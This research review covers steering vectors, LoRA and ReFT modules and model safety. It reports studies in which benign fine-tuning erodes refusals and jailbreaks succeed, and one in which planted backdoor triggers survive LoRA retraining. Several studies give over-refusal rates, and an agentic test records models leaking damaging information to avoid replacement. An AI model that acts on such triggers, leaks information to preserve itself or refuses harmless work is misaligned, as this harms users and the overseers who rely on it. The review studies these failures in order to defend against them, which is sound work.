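Prompting had the highest average score, 0.894. LoReFT scored 0.741, full fine-tuning 0.676, LoRA 0.615 and a rank-1 version of ReFT 0.543. A vector computed as the difference between average hidden states with and without the concept scored 0.239, and a trained steering vector scored 0.026. The full fine-tuning figure covers only 20 concepts on the smaller model. For steering vectors and rank-1 ReFT, the researchers picked the best of 14 strengths for each concept, but they used LoRA and LoReFT as trained.

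Prompting's lead came from the 9B model, where it scored about 1.07 and LoReFT about 0.77. On Gemma-2-2B the two were level. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) points out that the comparison also favours prompting because the models had already learned to follow instructions. Raising the steering strength made the answers less relevant with every steering method, and at the earlier layers the concept score rose and then fell.

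The very low score for trained vectors came largely from Wu, Arora and colleagues keeping the strength at 1 during training and changing it only afterwards. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, varied the strength at random during training, which raised the score on the 9B model from 0.024 to 0.788. They then used pairs of answers to train the vector to make the answer containing the concept more likely than the plain one when it was added, and the plain answer more likely when its direction was removed from the hidden state. Bao and colleagues improved the scores again by training the strength along with the vector and editing only a few prompt tokens.

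| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Qwen2.5-32B, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.777 | not tested |
| Vector trained at one strength | 0.072 | 0.024 | not tested |
| Vector trained at random strengths | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| The same, trained on pairs of answers | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| Prompt-only vector, trained on pairs | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

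The best vectors now beat prompting on two of these three models. Training on pairs also makes it possible to subtract a concept. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that this method suppressed concepts as well as ordinary training did on Gemma-2, and better on the larger Gemma-3 models.

Poor choices of direction explain some other low scores. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks hidden states into thousands of features, each with its own direction, which people then try to label. Steering with these features scored 0.165 in *AxBench*. Jørgensen and Hansen selected and labelled features using posts that people had already tagged by subject, and chose a strength for each feature. Steering then performed close to LoRA, though still below prompting.

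These overall scores leave out most side effects. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on the two Gemma-2 models and also measured knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusals. Every method that edits hidden states and expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects overall. One of the strongest, a trained edit at every layer whose strength varies by token, raised the concept score by 1.30 out of 2 on the 9B model, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the other measures. Increasing the strength generally increased both concept expression and side effects. With instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, the answers often still expressed the concept but became less relevant and less fluent. The study didn't include Bao and colleagues' prompt-only vectors.

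### What steering costs

Bao and colleagues tested their vectors on short versions of MMLU and GSM8K while steering towards each of 50 concepts. These are the average accuracies for vectors trained on single answers rather than pairs:

| Model and test | No steering | Prompting | Vector on every token | Vector on four prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MMLU | 54.0% | 53.7% | 41.5% | 52.9% |
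| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 79.0% | 61.0% | 10.7% | 50.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MMLU | 74.0% | 62.1% | 54.2% | 55.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 93.0% | 88.6% | 8.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MMLU | 74.0% | 63.8% | 41.1% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, GSM8K | 97.0% | 93.4% | 6.6% | 78.2% |

Applying a vector to every token left the models almost unable to do arithmetic. Editing four prompt tokens did far less damage, but Qwen still lost 19 points on GSM8K. Prompting also lowered the scores, so some loss seems unavoidable when a model has to mention an unrelated concept while solving a problem.

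In a search over ten concepts, editing the first two and last two tokens of the prompt worked best. Editing every prompt token expressed the concept most strongly but gave worse answers overall. Editing so few tokens was a drawback on Gemma-2-2B with GSM8K prompts, which were about 1,000 tokens long. The prompt-only vector scored 0.36 for steering, compared with 0.66 for the vector applied to every token. On Qwen, the prompt-only vector scored higher, with 1.04 compared with 0.75.

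Reducing the strength of the vectors applied to every token to 80% or 50% protected the models' abilities, but made the steering easier to defeat with a prompt that told the model to avoid the concept. Vectors applied only to the prompt offered a better balance between preserving abilities and resisting such prompts.

A short edit can be enough to change other behaviours as well. In *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), adding a vector to the last prompt token made OLMo 3 7B begin with "Sorry" and continue to refuse without further steering. Steering for longer gave slightly more control but reduced general ability more.

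The loss also varies with the direction and the model. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) reports that vectors computed by one method lowered Llama-2-7B's MMLU score from 0.66 to 0.49, while vectors computed by another method for the same behaviour left it unchanged. On Qwen2.5-7B, vectors from the first method lowered the score only from 0.68 to 0.67. The severe losses in *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) come from a test at a single strength, which can't show whether a weaker edit would have kept both the behaviour and the ability.

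Even a well-chosen strength doesn't affect every request in the same way. Earlier research reviewed in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that the same vector can have a strong effect on some prompts and no effect or the opposite effect on others. Vectors can have unexpected effects partly because they often mix several concepts. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, mention a happiness vector that made a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. They split such vectors into components and found some related to refusal in a vector meant to produce unsafe answers. Subtracting only those components changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

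## Do a model's existing refusals survive when only a module is trained?

Existing refusals often do not survive. Training a small module on harmless data can make a model answer dangerous requests that it used to refuse. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially refused when asked how to rob a bank. After LoRA training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, the general instruction dataset, it started to set out a plan. It still refused after the same amount of training on GSM8K's mathematics problems.

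The frozen model here is a chat model already trained to refuse harmful requests, not a base model. Detaching the module brings the refusals back, but while it is attached, even a small change can determine whether the model refuses or answers. Suppose the chat model gives a 90% probability to a first word that begins a refusal and 10% to one that begins an answer. If a module trained only on helpful answers adds 3 to the answering word's score (its logit), the probability of a refusal falls to about 31%. Once an answer has begun, the model tends to continue it. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that safety training depends heavily on the first few tokens of a reply.

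People can also use small modules to remove refusals on purpose, as earlier research has shown, so freezing offers no protection against misuse either.

### Four kinds of module compared

In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) compared LoRA, IA3, prompt tuning and P-tuning, a more elaborate form of prompt tuning. They applied each method to four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, training on about 20,800 examples from one of two harmless conversation datasets. They used six training settings, which differed in dataset, learning rate, number of passes through the data and training objective, and ran each three times. They discarded 10 models that broke down and 19 that became much worse at conversation, which left 235.

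They then gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, such as fraud and malware. The safety score is the percentage of replies that Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, classified as safe. The score fell by 2.58 points on average, which was not statistically significant. It rose for some models and fell for others.

P-tuning lowered the average score in all 11 categories and prompt tuning lowered it in seven, while LoRA and IA3 each raised it in six. IA3's overall effect varied the least, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, compared with 10.9 for P-tuning.

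The choice of chat model mattered as much. Llama 3 and Gemma started with almost the same score, 93.9% and 92.1%, but Llama barely changed while Gemma got worse in every category. Qwen2.5 started at 83.9% and improved slightly. Mistral started at 55.2% and varied most. LoRA and IA3 often made it safer, but P-tuning produced some of the largest drops in the study. Mistral's developers describe no safety training for this model, so it had fewer refusals that further training could remove.

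Taraghi and colleagues suggest that soft prompts may bypass a model's safeguards because they change its input more directly. Another possibility is that P-tuning harmed the models as a whole, not just their refusals, since the soft-prompt models that lost safety also tended to lose conversational quality.

Low learning rates may also make LoRA and IA3 look safer than they are in normal use. Four of the six settings used a rate of 0.00002, a tenth of the LoRA rate in the other studies described here, and a module that has learned little will barely affect refusals. This can't be the whole explanation, because the other two settings used 0.001 and the learning rate had no consistent effect on safety. In a further test on programming data, with 96 more models and only the low rate, overall safety fell significantly, though LoRA and IA3 again preserved it better than the soft prompts.

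### Why studies of LoRA disagree

*HyperSafe* reports much larger losses. Aliev and colleagues trained LoRAs for Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on a range of harmless datasets and tested the models on three sets of harmful requests. Before training, the models gave harmful replies to between 0.2% and 4.7% of requests, depending on the set. After training, the average rates over 12 datasets were between 19% and 31%.

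Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found no such general rise. They trained LoRAs on four chat models for up to five passes and kept the version with the highest accuracy on the new task, as a developer would. These are the percentages of harmful replies to 1,840 harmful requests, according to Llama Guard 3:

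| Chat model | Before training | After mathematics | After science reasoning | After science multiple choice | After true-or-false questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the training data. The *HyperSafe* averages include general instruction datasets, which caused some of the largest increases in harmful replies. On AdvBench, one of the three sets of requests, Llama gave harmful replies to 85.6% of the requests after training on the instruction dataset OpenHermes, but to 0.8% after learning to sort news articles by topic. On similar tasks, the two studies' results are close. After training on the true-or-false questions, the rate for the 8B Llama models rose from 4.0%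 to 9.7% in *HyperSafe* and from 5.1% to 7.8% in the other study. After training on mathematics, it rose from 4.0% to 8.6% and from 5.1% to 6.9%, respectively.

Cao and colleagues also found that training on instruction data usually weakened refusals more than training on mathematics or medical exam questions. They tested seven chat models with three runs each. After LoRA training on Alpaca, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points in all 21 runs. With two other instruction datasets, it rose that much in 18 and 15 runs. Training on mathematics or medical exam questions usually changed the share by only a few points, though mathematics raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2 13B. Instruction data may weaken refusals more because it trains a model to answer whatever a user asks, and a harmful request looks much like any other request.

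The two highest figures in the table have a different cause. After training on multiple-choice science questions, the Qwen models often replied to harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard 3 labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter gives no dangerous help. The models had lost some of their ability to write sentences, and the grading counted this as a loss of safety. Some of the high rates in *HyperSafe* may contain the same error, since two of its multiple-choice datasets also produced large rises. *HyperSafe* used a different grader, however, and reading a sample of the replies would show whether the error occurred there too.

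The choice of harmful requests can reverse a result. After mathematics training, Llama-3.1 8B gave fewer harmful replies than before on one set of requests and more on another. Results also depend on whether safety is measured by harmfulness or by compliance, because a reply can comply with a request without containing anything that a safety grader considers harmful. In the smallest Llama model, harmful replies became less common between the first and fifth passes through Alpaca, while replies that complied became more common.

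The results of these studies also conflict on whether LoRA preserves refusals better than full fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues found that it does. After training on instruction data, Llama-3.1 8B answered 34% to 59% of harmful requests with a LoRA and 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning. Qwen3 8B answered 23% to 34% with a LoRA and 41% to 71% after full fine-tuning. *HyperSafe* reports the opposite on four question-answering tasks, where the average harmful rate was 21.8% with LoRA and 14.6% after full fine-tuning, although both methods had learned the tasks equally well.

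The strength of the LoRA training may explain the reversal. Cao and colleagues modified only the attention matrices and trained on 1,600 examples, whereas Aliev and colleagues modified every linear layer and trained on each dataset three times over. Chance may also contribute. *HyperSafe* gives the harmful rate for the LoRA trained on science questions as 41.7% in its main results but 8.6% in the comparison with full fine-tuning, apparently on the same requests. If these are two runs, they differ by far more than the two methods do. Cao and colleagues also found that repeated runs of one set-up differed by as much as 26 points.

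### Recognising harm without refusing

A model might stop refusing because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it still does but answers anyway. Cao and colleagues tested this with probes, which classify a request as harmful or harmless using a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's hidden state. They fitted the probes on the original chat models and applied them, without refitting, to 138 fine-tuned versions.

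They read the hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the reply. The second token is part of the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's text from the model's, and is where the model computes the first word of its answer.

At the end of the request, the probes for every fine-tuned model separated harmful from harmless requests as well as they had before training, even for a model that answered 92% of the harmful requests. But just before the reply, the typical separation between the two groups had fallen to 38% of its original size in models that had become much more willing to answer harmful requests, and to 87% in the other models. The hidden states for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless ones, and had moved furthest for requests the model went on to answer.

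This suggests that harmless training leaves the recognition of harm largely intact and weakens the step that turns it into a refusal. That step can weaken quickly. In LoRA runs that ended with weaker refusals, half of the separation was typically gone after 200 training examples, before half of the eventual rise in harmful answers had appeared. Some change at this position is normal, because all the training affects how replies begin. A probe for the length of the request also got worse there, but its decline tracked the loss of refusals much less closely.

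The evidence is correlational. A probe can show that a hidden state contains information, but not that the model uses it, and the team did not alter the hidden states to see whether refusals returned. The probes were also less reliable on requests from unfamiliar sources. At the original threshold, the probe at the end of the request flagged only 27% to 51% of new harmful requests, even in the original chat models. A developer would need to recalibrate it before using it as an alarm.

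The study covered LoRA and full fine-tuning, but not methods that edit hidden states, such as LoReFT. Still, a typical LoReFT module edits the hidden states of the last few prompt tokens, which would include the position where the refusal signal weakened, so there is little reason to expect it to preserve refusals.

### Protecting refusals during training

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, tried to make such edits safer. Before training, they find a small set of directions in the chat model's hidden states that are associated with refusal. They then train an ordinary LoReFT edit while penalising any movement along those directions:

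total loss = task loss + λ‖Pδ‖²

Here δ is the edit's change to a hidden state, and P keeps only the part of δ that lies along the refusal directions. For example, if the only refusal direction is (1, 0, 0), the edit (2, 1, 0) has a penalty of 4λ, while the edit (0, 1, 0) has none. The module can therefore learn edits orthogonal to the refusal directions without penalty.

The penalty limits the damage but doesn't rule it out, because later layers can turn a permitted change into one that affects refusals. The table compares RefusalGuard with ordinary LoRA after training on harmless data. Each range covers three sets of harmful requests.

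| Chat model and training data | Harmful requests answered: LoRA | Harmful requests answered: RefusalGuard | Task accuracy: LoRA | Task accuracy: RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, mathematics | 39–46% | 5–7% | 78.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, mathematics | 34–39% | 3.5–5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, medicine | 33–38% | 4–5.2% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, general instructions | 34.5–39.5% | 4.8–5.5% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

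A separate test on Llama shows that the penalty, and not just the use of hidden-state edits, helps preserve refusals. With λ at zero, which is plain LoReFT, the model answered 41% of harmful requests, up from 7% before training. It answered 12% with λ at 0.1 and 7%, the original level, with λ at 0.5. The task score fell from 78.1% with λ at zero to 77.2% at 0.1 and 74.9% at 0.5. The result for plain LoReFT is some of the only direct evidence that a ReFT module can weaken refusals, although the paper doesn't make clear whether the training data for this test was harmless.

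The LoRA results in this comparison look unusually bad. Cao and colleagues trained LoRAs on the same Llama model with the same mathematics and medical datasets, and their models answered no more than 1.4% of harmful requests, which is lower than the rate for the models protected by RefusalGuard. Longer training, a different grader or different requests might explain the gap, but the penalty would help much less if a developer's LoRA had hardly weakened refusals.

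Another method, SafeLoRA, corrects a LoRA after training. It uses the difference in weights between the chat model and its base model to estimate where safety training acted, then adjusts the parts of the LoRA that fit this difference poorly. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the results depended on the model and the task. For Llama-3.1 8B after mathematics training, one SafeLoRA setting cut harmful replies from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy by less than a point. The safest setting cut them to 2.5% but lowered accuracy from 68.5% to 49.7%. For Qwen3 8B after science reasoning training, even the safest setting produced harmful replies slightly more often than ordinary LoRA and was about 10 points less accurate.

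### Adding a network that decides when to refuse

*HyperSafe* leaves the weakened model unchanged and adds a side network with 3% to 4% as many parameters. For each request, the side network computes a score between 0 and 1 from the main model's hidden states. If the score is at least 0.5, the system returns a refusal. Otherwise, the main model answers.

Training a new side network for every fine-tuned model would be slow, so Aliev and colleagues trained a generator to produce its weights. A developer runs 50 ordinary prompts from the new task through the fine-tuned model and averages the hidden states at each layer. The generator converts these averages into a side network in under a minute, with no further training. The team trained the generator on models fine-tuned on 18 datasets and tested it on models fine-tuned on four others. They repeated this with three different groups of four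 test datasets.

Harmful replies fell below 1% for all tested models. Average task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.5% for Llama and from 73.0% to 72.8% for Qwen, though Llama lost about 3.5 points on two of the datasets. A competing repair, retraining the model on a single safety example, also reduced harmful replies but lowered Llama's average accuracy to 54.0%.

A system that refused everything would produce no harmful replies, so the side network's effect on harmless requests matters just as much. The accuracy figures are somewhat reassuring, because blocking ordinary task questions would lower them. When the team removed the part of the generator's training that discourages needless blocking, average accuracy on four tasks fell from 61.6% to 48.9%. But those tasks consist mostly of ordinary questions about science, mathematics and short texts, so they don't show how often the network would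 refuse a harmless request that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Neither *HyperSafe* nor *RefusalGuard* reports a test of over-refusal on such requests.

### Planted behaviour survives too

Keeping what a model learned earlier is a disadvantage when some of it is unwanted. An attacker can train a model to give a chosen answer to a particular word or sentence and behave normally otherwise. A developer who downloads such a model might hope that further training on clean data will remove the planted response.

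Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, tested this by planting two kinds of trigger in BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA text classifiers, then training the models on clean film reviews, customer reviews or sentences to be judged for grammar, which gave 18 combinations. After LoRA training, the triggers still worked 84% to 100% of the time. Full fine-tuning weakened them more than LoRA did in 15 combinations, and in the other three the trigger worked every time with either method. But full fine-tuning brought the success rate below half in only eight combinations, and it barely weakened the triggers on the grammar task.

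Planted responses therefore seem to survive LoRA training much better than refusals do, probably because clean training data doesn't contain the trigger, so nothing in it conflicts with the planted response. Instruction data teaches the model to answer requests, which conflicts with refusing.

Luong and Chen argue that low rank isn't the main reason LoRA leaves triggers in place. In their analysis, the new training has to strengthen the correct answer until it outweighs the planted one, and a LoRA's change is usually too weak for that. In a simplified model, the developer would have to multiply the LoRA's change by more than

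(ρ₁/ρ₂) × (σ₀/σ₁)

The first fraction is how strongly the trigger favours the planted answer divided by how clearly the LoRA favours the correct one. The second is the largest singular value of the original matrix divided by that of the LoRA's change. If the first fraction is 1 and the second is 50, the developer would need a steering strength above 50. In the paper's experiments, raising the strength of an ordinary LoRA did eventually suppress the trigger, but very high strengths also reduced accuracy on normal text.

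They therefore changed the training so that the LoRA relies less on the original weights and avoids their main directions, and then scaled up the result. On film reviews, this cut the triggers' success rate to 2–17% with little loss of accuracy. On the grammar task, one trigger still worked 60% of the time in BERT and 75% in RoBERTa.

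## Can safe behaviour be put into a removable module?

A small module can make a model refuse many more harmful requests, and detaching it restores the original model exactly. In most tests, though, the module also made the model refuse more harmless requests or lowered some of its other scores. These side effects were usually smaller when a switch turned the module on only for requests that looked harmful. Anyone who has the weights can detach the module, so it offers little protection once an operator no longer controls how the model runs.

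### A LoRA trained only on refusals

Safety training often makes a model worse at other things, so developers usually mix ordinary instruction data into the safety data. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, argue that using a LoRA makes this mixing unnecessary. They trained LoRAs only on about 4,000 jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals), each paired with a safe response. For comparison, they ran full fine-tuning on the same examples, with and without 12,000 general instructions mixed in.

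The table shows the share of jailbreaks from a separate test set that drew a reply Llama Guard 2 classified as unsafe. An AI judge scored conversation out of 10.

| Chat model and training | Successful jailbreaks | Conversation | MMLU | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 40.1% | 7.65 | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| Full, safety data only | 0.1% | 6.64 | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| Full, mixed data | 16.3% | 6.80 | 68.8% | 61.4% |
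| LoRA, safety data only | 7.8% | 7.64 | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, original | 18.3% | 7.43 | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Full, safety data only | 0.1% | 6.06 | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| Full, mixed data | 15.3% | 7.10 | 63.4% | 42.0% |
| LoRA, safety data only | 0.5% | 7.31 | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 56.7% | 6.55 | 56.8% | 10.0% |
| Full, safety data only | 0.0% | 3.08 | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| Full, mixed data | 29.4% | 5.83 | 55.5% | 14.4% |
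| LoRA, safety data only | 7.2% | 6.20 | 53.4% | 12.6% |

LoRA gave the best balance between safety and retained capabilities on all three models. On a larger, 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it cut successful jailbreaks from 29.6% to 6.1% but lost 2.2 points on MMLU and 3.8 on mathematics. Full fine-tuning on the safety data lost 30.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on mathematics.

After full fine-tuning, Llama scored 9.3% on MMLU. Guessing would give about 25%, so the low score doesn't show that the training erased Llama's knowledge. The scoring program looked for the correct letter at the start of the answer, and Mou and colleagues found that the fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless questions. Llama scored higher after training on the mixed data than it had originally, so this test depends heavily on the form of the answer.

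Full fine-tuning also made Qwen more likely to refuse than LoRA did. The study used only one learning rate for each method, so full fine-tuning at a lower rate might have kept more of the model's ability. The result for Llama is stronger evidence for LoRA, because both methods made that model almost equally safe.

LoRA's advantage was less clear with preference training, which teaches a model to favour the safe response in a pair. On Qwen, 29.4% of jailbreaks still succeeded after LoRA training, compared with 16.0% after full fine-tuning on the same safety data, although LoRA preserved mathematical ability better.

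The researchers also added new jailbreak data in three rounds, training another LoRA each time. The jailbreak success rate on Llama fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, then 5.8%, then 1.5%, while the MMLU score fell by less than a point. The most important omission is that they did not test whether the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### The orthogonality explanation

Mou and colleagues argue that the LoRA preserves ability because it responds to different input directions from those the original matrix mainly uses. They split the original matrix and the trained change into singular components and take the eight strongest input directions of each. With these directions as the columns of V₀ for the original and V_Δ for the change, they compute

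V_ΔᵀV₀

Each entry is the cosine similarity between one direction of the LoRA's change and one direction of the original matrix. Suppose the original matrix mainly uses (1, 0, 0) and the LoRA responds only to (0, 1, 0). The LoRA then has no effect on the input (5, 0, 0), but the input (5, 2, 0) activates it in proportion to the second component, 2.

The largest similarities were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. But a matrix of width 4,096 has thousands of input directions, and this test covers only eight. If the matrix has full rank, it uses every direction to some extent, so no change can be orthogonal to all the directions it uses. A LoRA with random directions would also score below 0.1, since even the largest of several thousand similarities between random directions would be only about 0.06.

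Orthogonality doesn't guarantee retention either. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* linked forgetting to intruder dimensions, which are directions unlike any of the original ones. *CSULoRA* (2026) estimates safety-related directions by comparing a base model's weights with those of its safety-trained version, but warns that such estimates may be noisy, incomplete or entangled with other learning.

The same study includes a simpler and more informative comparison of the LoRA with full fine-tuning. The LoRA changed most weight matrices more than full fine-tuning did, but it changed the hidden states less on ordinary requests and more on jailbreaks. This is consistent with the LoRA responding mainly to harmful requests, whatever the underlying geometry.

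### Switching the module on only when needed

*CLEAR* (2026) found much less benefit from an ordinary safety LoRA. It compared full fine-tuning, a LoRA that was always active and a LoRA with a switch, all trained on the same safety data. The switch is a small network that reads the frozen model's hidden states for the prompt and computes a score between 0 and 1, which sets the LoRA's steering strength for the whole answer. The switch is trained to give harmful requests higher scores, and the LoRA is trained only on safe responses to harmful requests.

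| Chat model and training | Successful harmful requests | Harmless requests refused | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, original | 32.3% | 2.8% | 75.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.0% | 10.8% | 66.3% |
| LoRA, always active | 0.0% | 6.4% | 66.7% |
| LoRA with switch | 0.5% | 4.8% | 73.5% |
| Gemma-2 2B, original | 9.5% | 4.8% | 46.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.0% | 5.2% | 38.1% |
| LoRA, always active | 1.0% | 4.4% | 38.2% |
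| LoRA with switch | 0.0% | 9.6% | 41.6% |

The always-active LoRA reduced mathematical performance as much as full fine-tuning did, so training a separate module doesn't by itself protect other abilities. Mou and colleagues saw almost no loss, possibly because they used different safety data. Adding the switch recovered most of the lost performance on Llama, but on Gemma it recovered less than half and doubled over-refusal.

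A switch can also fail to react to a harmful request, which then reaches a nearly unprotected model. *CLEAR* tested how well the switch's scores separated harmful from harmless requests on four Qwen2.5 models. Larger models ranked the requests better, but even on the 7B model the two groups' average scores differed by only 0.24, which is far from a clean on-off decision. The 7B model still kept its full mathematics score, but this can't be attributed to the switch because there was no comparison with an always-active LoRA.

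*Safin-1* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, provides evidence on a larger model. Its models store matrices that summarise earlier text, and can use them or not at each token. The team froze models with 4 billion and 35 billion parameters and trained an extra set of matrices, called a Safety State, on 1,000 harmful and 915 harmless requests. For comparison, they trained a rank-8 LoRA on the same examples.

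On the 35-billion-parameter model, the average success rate over five sets of attacks fell from 5.9% to 2.8% with the Safety State and 3.0% with the LoRA. The rate of refusing harmless requests rose from 17.6% to 19.6% with the Safety State and 27.6% with the LoRA. On the smaller model, it rose from 8.6% to 9.0% with the Safety State and 13.6% with the LoRA. The LoRA caused the larger increases even though its training included harmless examples. Both modules also lowered the larger model's average score across four ability tests, from 82.1% to 78.6% with the Safety State and 79.4% with the LoRA.

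### Disentangled Safety Adapters

A LoRA changes the hidden states from which the model computes its answer. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, instead put the safety module beside the model. It reads the frozen model's hidden states but never alters them, and produces its own scores for the next token. The system combines the two sets of scores as

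softmax(λz_base + (1 − λ)z_safety)

At λ = 1 the output depends only on the base model, and at λ = 0 it depends only on the safety module. Suppose the base model scores answering 3 points higher than refusing, and the module scores refusing 5 points higher than answering. At λ = 0.75, the combined score for answering is higher by 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 point, which gives answering a probability of 73% if these are the only options. At λ = 0.5, the combined score for refusing is higher by 1 point, so refusing has a probability of 73%.

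The team tested several designs on Zephyr-7B, a chat model without explicit safety training. The first, a small side network, wrote poor answers and looked safer than it was because the safety test also gives useless replies low harm scores. A revised version learned corrections to the base model's output scores instead of writing answers by itself. A third design copied the model's last two layers and trained a LoRA on the copy, which added about 6% to the computation.

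They also trained a classifier that takes the same hidden states as input and activates the safety module only when a request looks unsafe. In the table, lower harm scores are better, and the last column gives a safety score on a separate set of harmful requests.

| System | Conversation | MMLU | Harm score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7.07 | 51.2% | 0.58 | 15 |
| Ordinary safety LoRA | 6.37 | 46.0% | 0.04 | 66 |
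| Copied layers with classifier | 7.07 | 50.2% | 0.11 | 55 |
| Side network with classifier | 6.89 | 48.7% | 0.04 | 74 |

Without the classifier, the copied layers did about as well as the LoRA. They reduced the harm score by 86% and kept 92% of the conversation score, while the LoRA reduced the harm score by 93% and kept 90% of the conversation score. Most of the improvement in retained ability therefore came from activating the module selectively, as in *CLEAR*. The experiment did not measure over-refusal.

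Such classifiers need little extra computation because they read the base model's hidden states. On Qwen2.5 7B, the best one ranked a random unsafe request above a random safe one 93% of the time, compared with 90% for separate classifiers with 25 million and 7 billion parameters. On the same measure for detecting invented content in summaries, the best attached classifier and the separate 7B classifier both scored 88%, and the 25-million-parameter classifier scored 61%. The attached classifier added less than 1% to the base model's computation, while the separate 7B classifier doubled it.

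Krishna and colleagues also present adjustable strength as an advantage over LoRA, because blending the outputs of a LoRA model and its base requires running both models. This advantage disappears if the operator scales an unmerged LoRA instead.

### How constitutional adapters work

In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja first trained modules on examples of harmful requests that failed or succeeded, but those modules worked poorly against unfamiliar jailbreaks. They therefore switched to documents that show good conduct in general and contain no harmful requests, adapting a method Anthropic had used to train whole models.

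They started from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which sets out the values and conduct Anthropic wants from them. Claude Opus 5 extracted principles from this text, invented situations that tested each principle and wrote documents about those situations. About 2,000 were conversations in which a user asks for help with a dilemma, and about 16,000 were stories about an AI character. A filtering step removed poor documents and any that named Claude or Anthropic.

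Almost the same process produced a control set from a handbook about careful work, which covers method but not ethics. The conversations in the control set are about topics such as gardening or planning a trip. The two sets have a similar format, and each contains about 18,000 documents and 45 million tokens.

The researchers then trained one rank-4 LoRA on each set, with the base model frozen. In Qwen3.5-4B, these LoRAs modified one attention matrix in each of eight layers, so each had 212,992 parameters. Subtracting the control LoRA (K) from the constitution LoRA (C) gives

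ΔW = B_C A_C − B_K A_K

which is itself a LoRA, of rank 8. They made a second kind of adapter from input-dependent steering vectors, each with a ReLU gate, in all 32 layers. Here they let the constitution and control vectors compute their edits from the same hidden state and added only the difference. Subtracting the trained parameters wouldn't work, because the gates are nonlinear.

The subtraction is meant to remove what both sets teach, such as the style of the documents. If a module were just two numbers, the first for style and the second for values, subtracting a control module of (2, 0) from a constitution module of (2, 3) would leave (0, 3), though real modules don't separate style from values this neatly.

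Finally, they attached the difference to the instruction-tuned version of the model without further training. LoRAs trained directly on that version resisted multi-turn attacks better but often made it refuse programming tasks, so neither approach was better overall.

### What constitutional adapters gained and lost

The results below are for Qwen3.5-4B. Those for the LoRAs and gated vectors are averages over three training runs. The refusal vector is an ordinary steering vector computed from harmful and harmless requests. A leak means that the model, acting as an email agent in a simulated company, sent out damaging information to serve its goal or avoid replacement.

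| Defence | Single-turn attacks succeed | Multi-turn attacks succeed | Leaks | Harmless requests refused | Coding | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 97% | 39% | 5% | 46% | 78% |
| Safety prompt | 13% | 93% | 41% | 10% | 44% | 77% |
| Refusal vector | 11% | 90% | 8% | 15% | 44% | 77% |
| Constitution LoRA | 3% | 83% | 2% | 22% | 21% | 61% |
| Difference LoRA | 4% | 67% | 3% | 24% | 25% | 64% |
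| Difference gated vectors | 11% | 67% | 3% | 26% | 38% | 65% |

Both difference adapters improved defence against multi-turn attacks by about 30 percentage points, far more than a prompt or an ordinary refusal vector did, but two-thirds of these attacks still succeeded. The subtraction did not help LoRA against single-turn attacks.

Averaged over two sets of harmless requests, over-refusal rose by 10 to 18 points. On the set in the table, the difference LoRA raised it by 7 to 35 points, depending on the training run. That LoRA also reduced the model's coding successes by nearly half, although MMLU fell by only 4 points and school mathematics by about 2. The refusal vector hardly affected coding or tool use.

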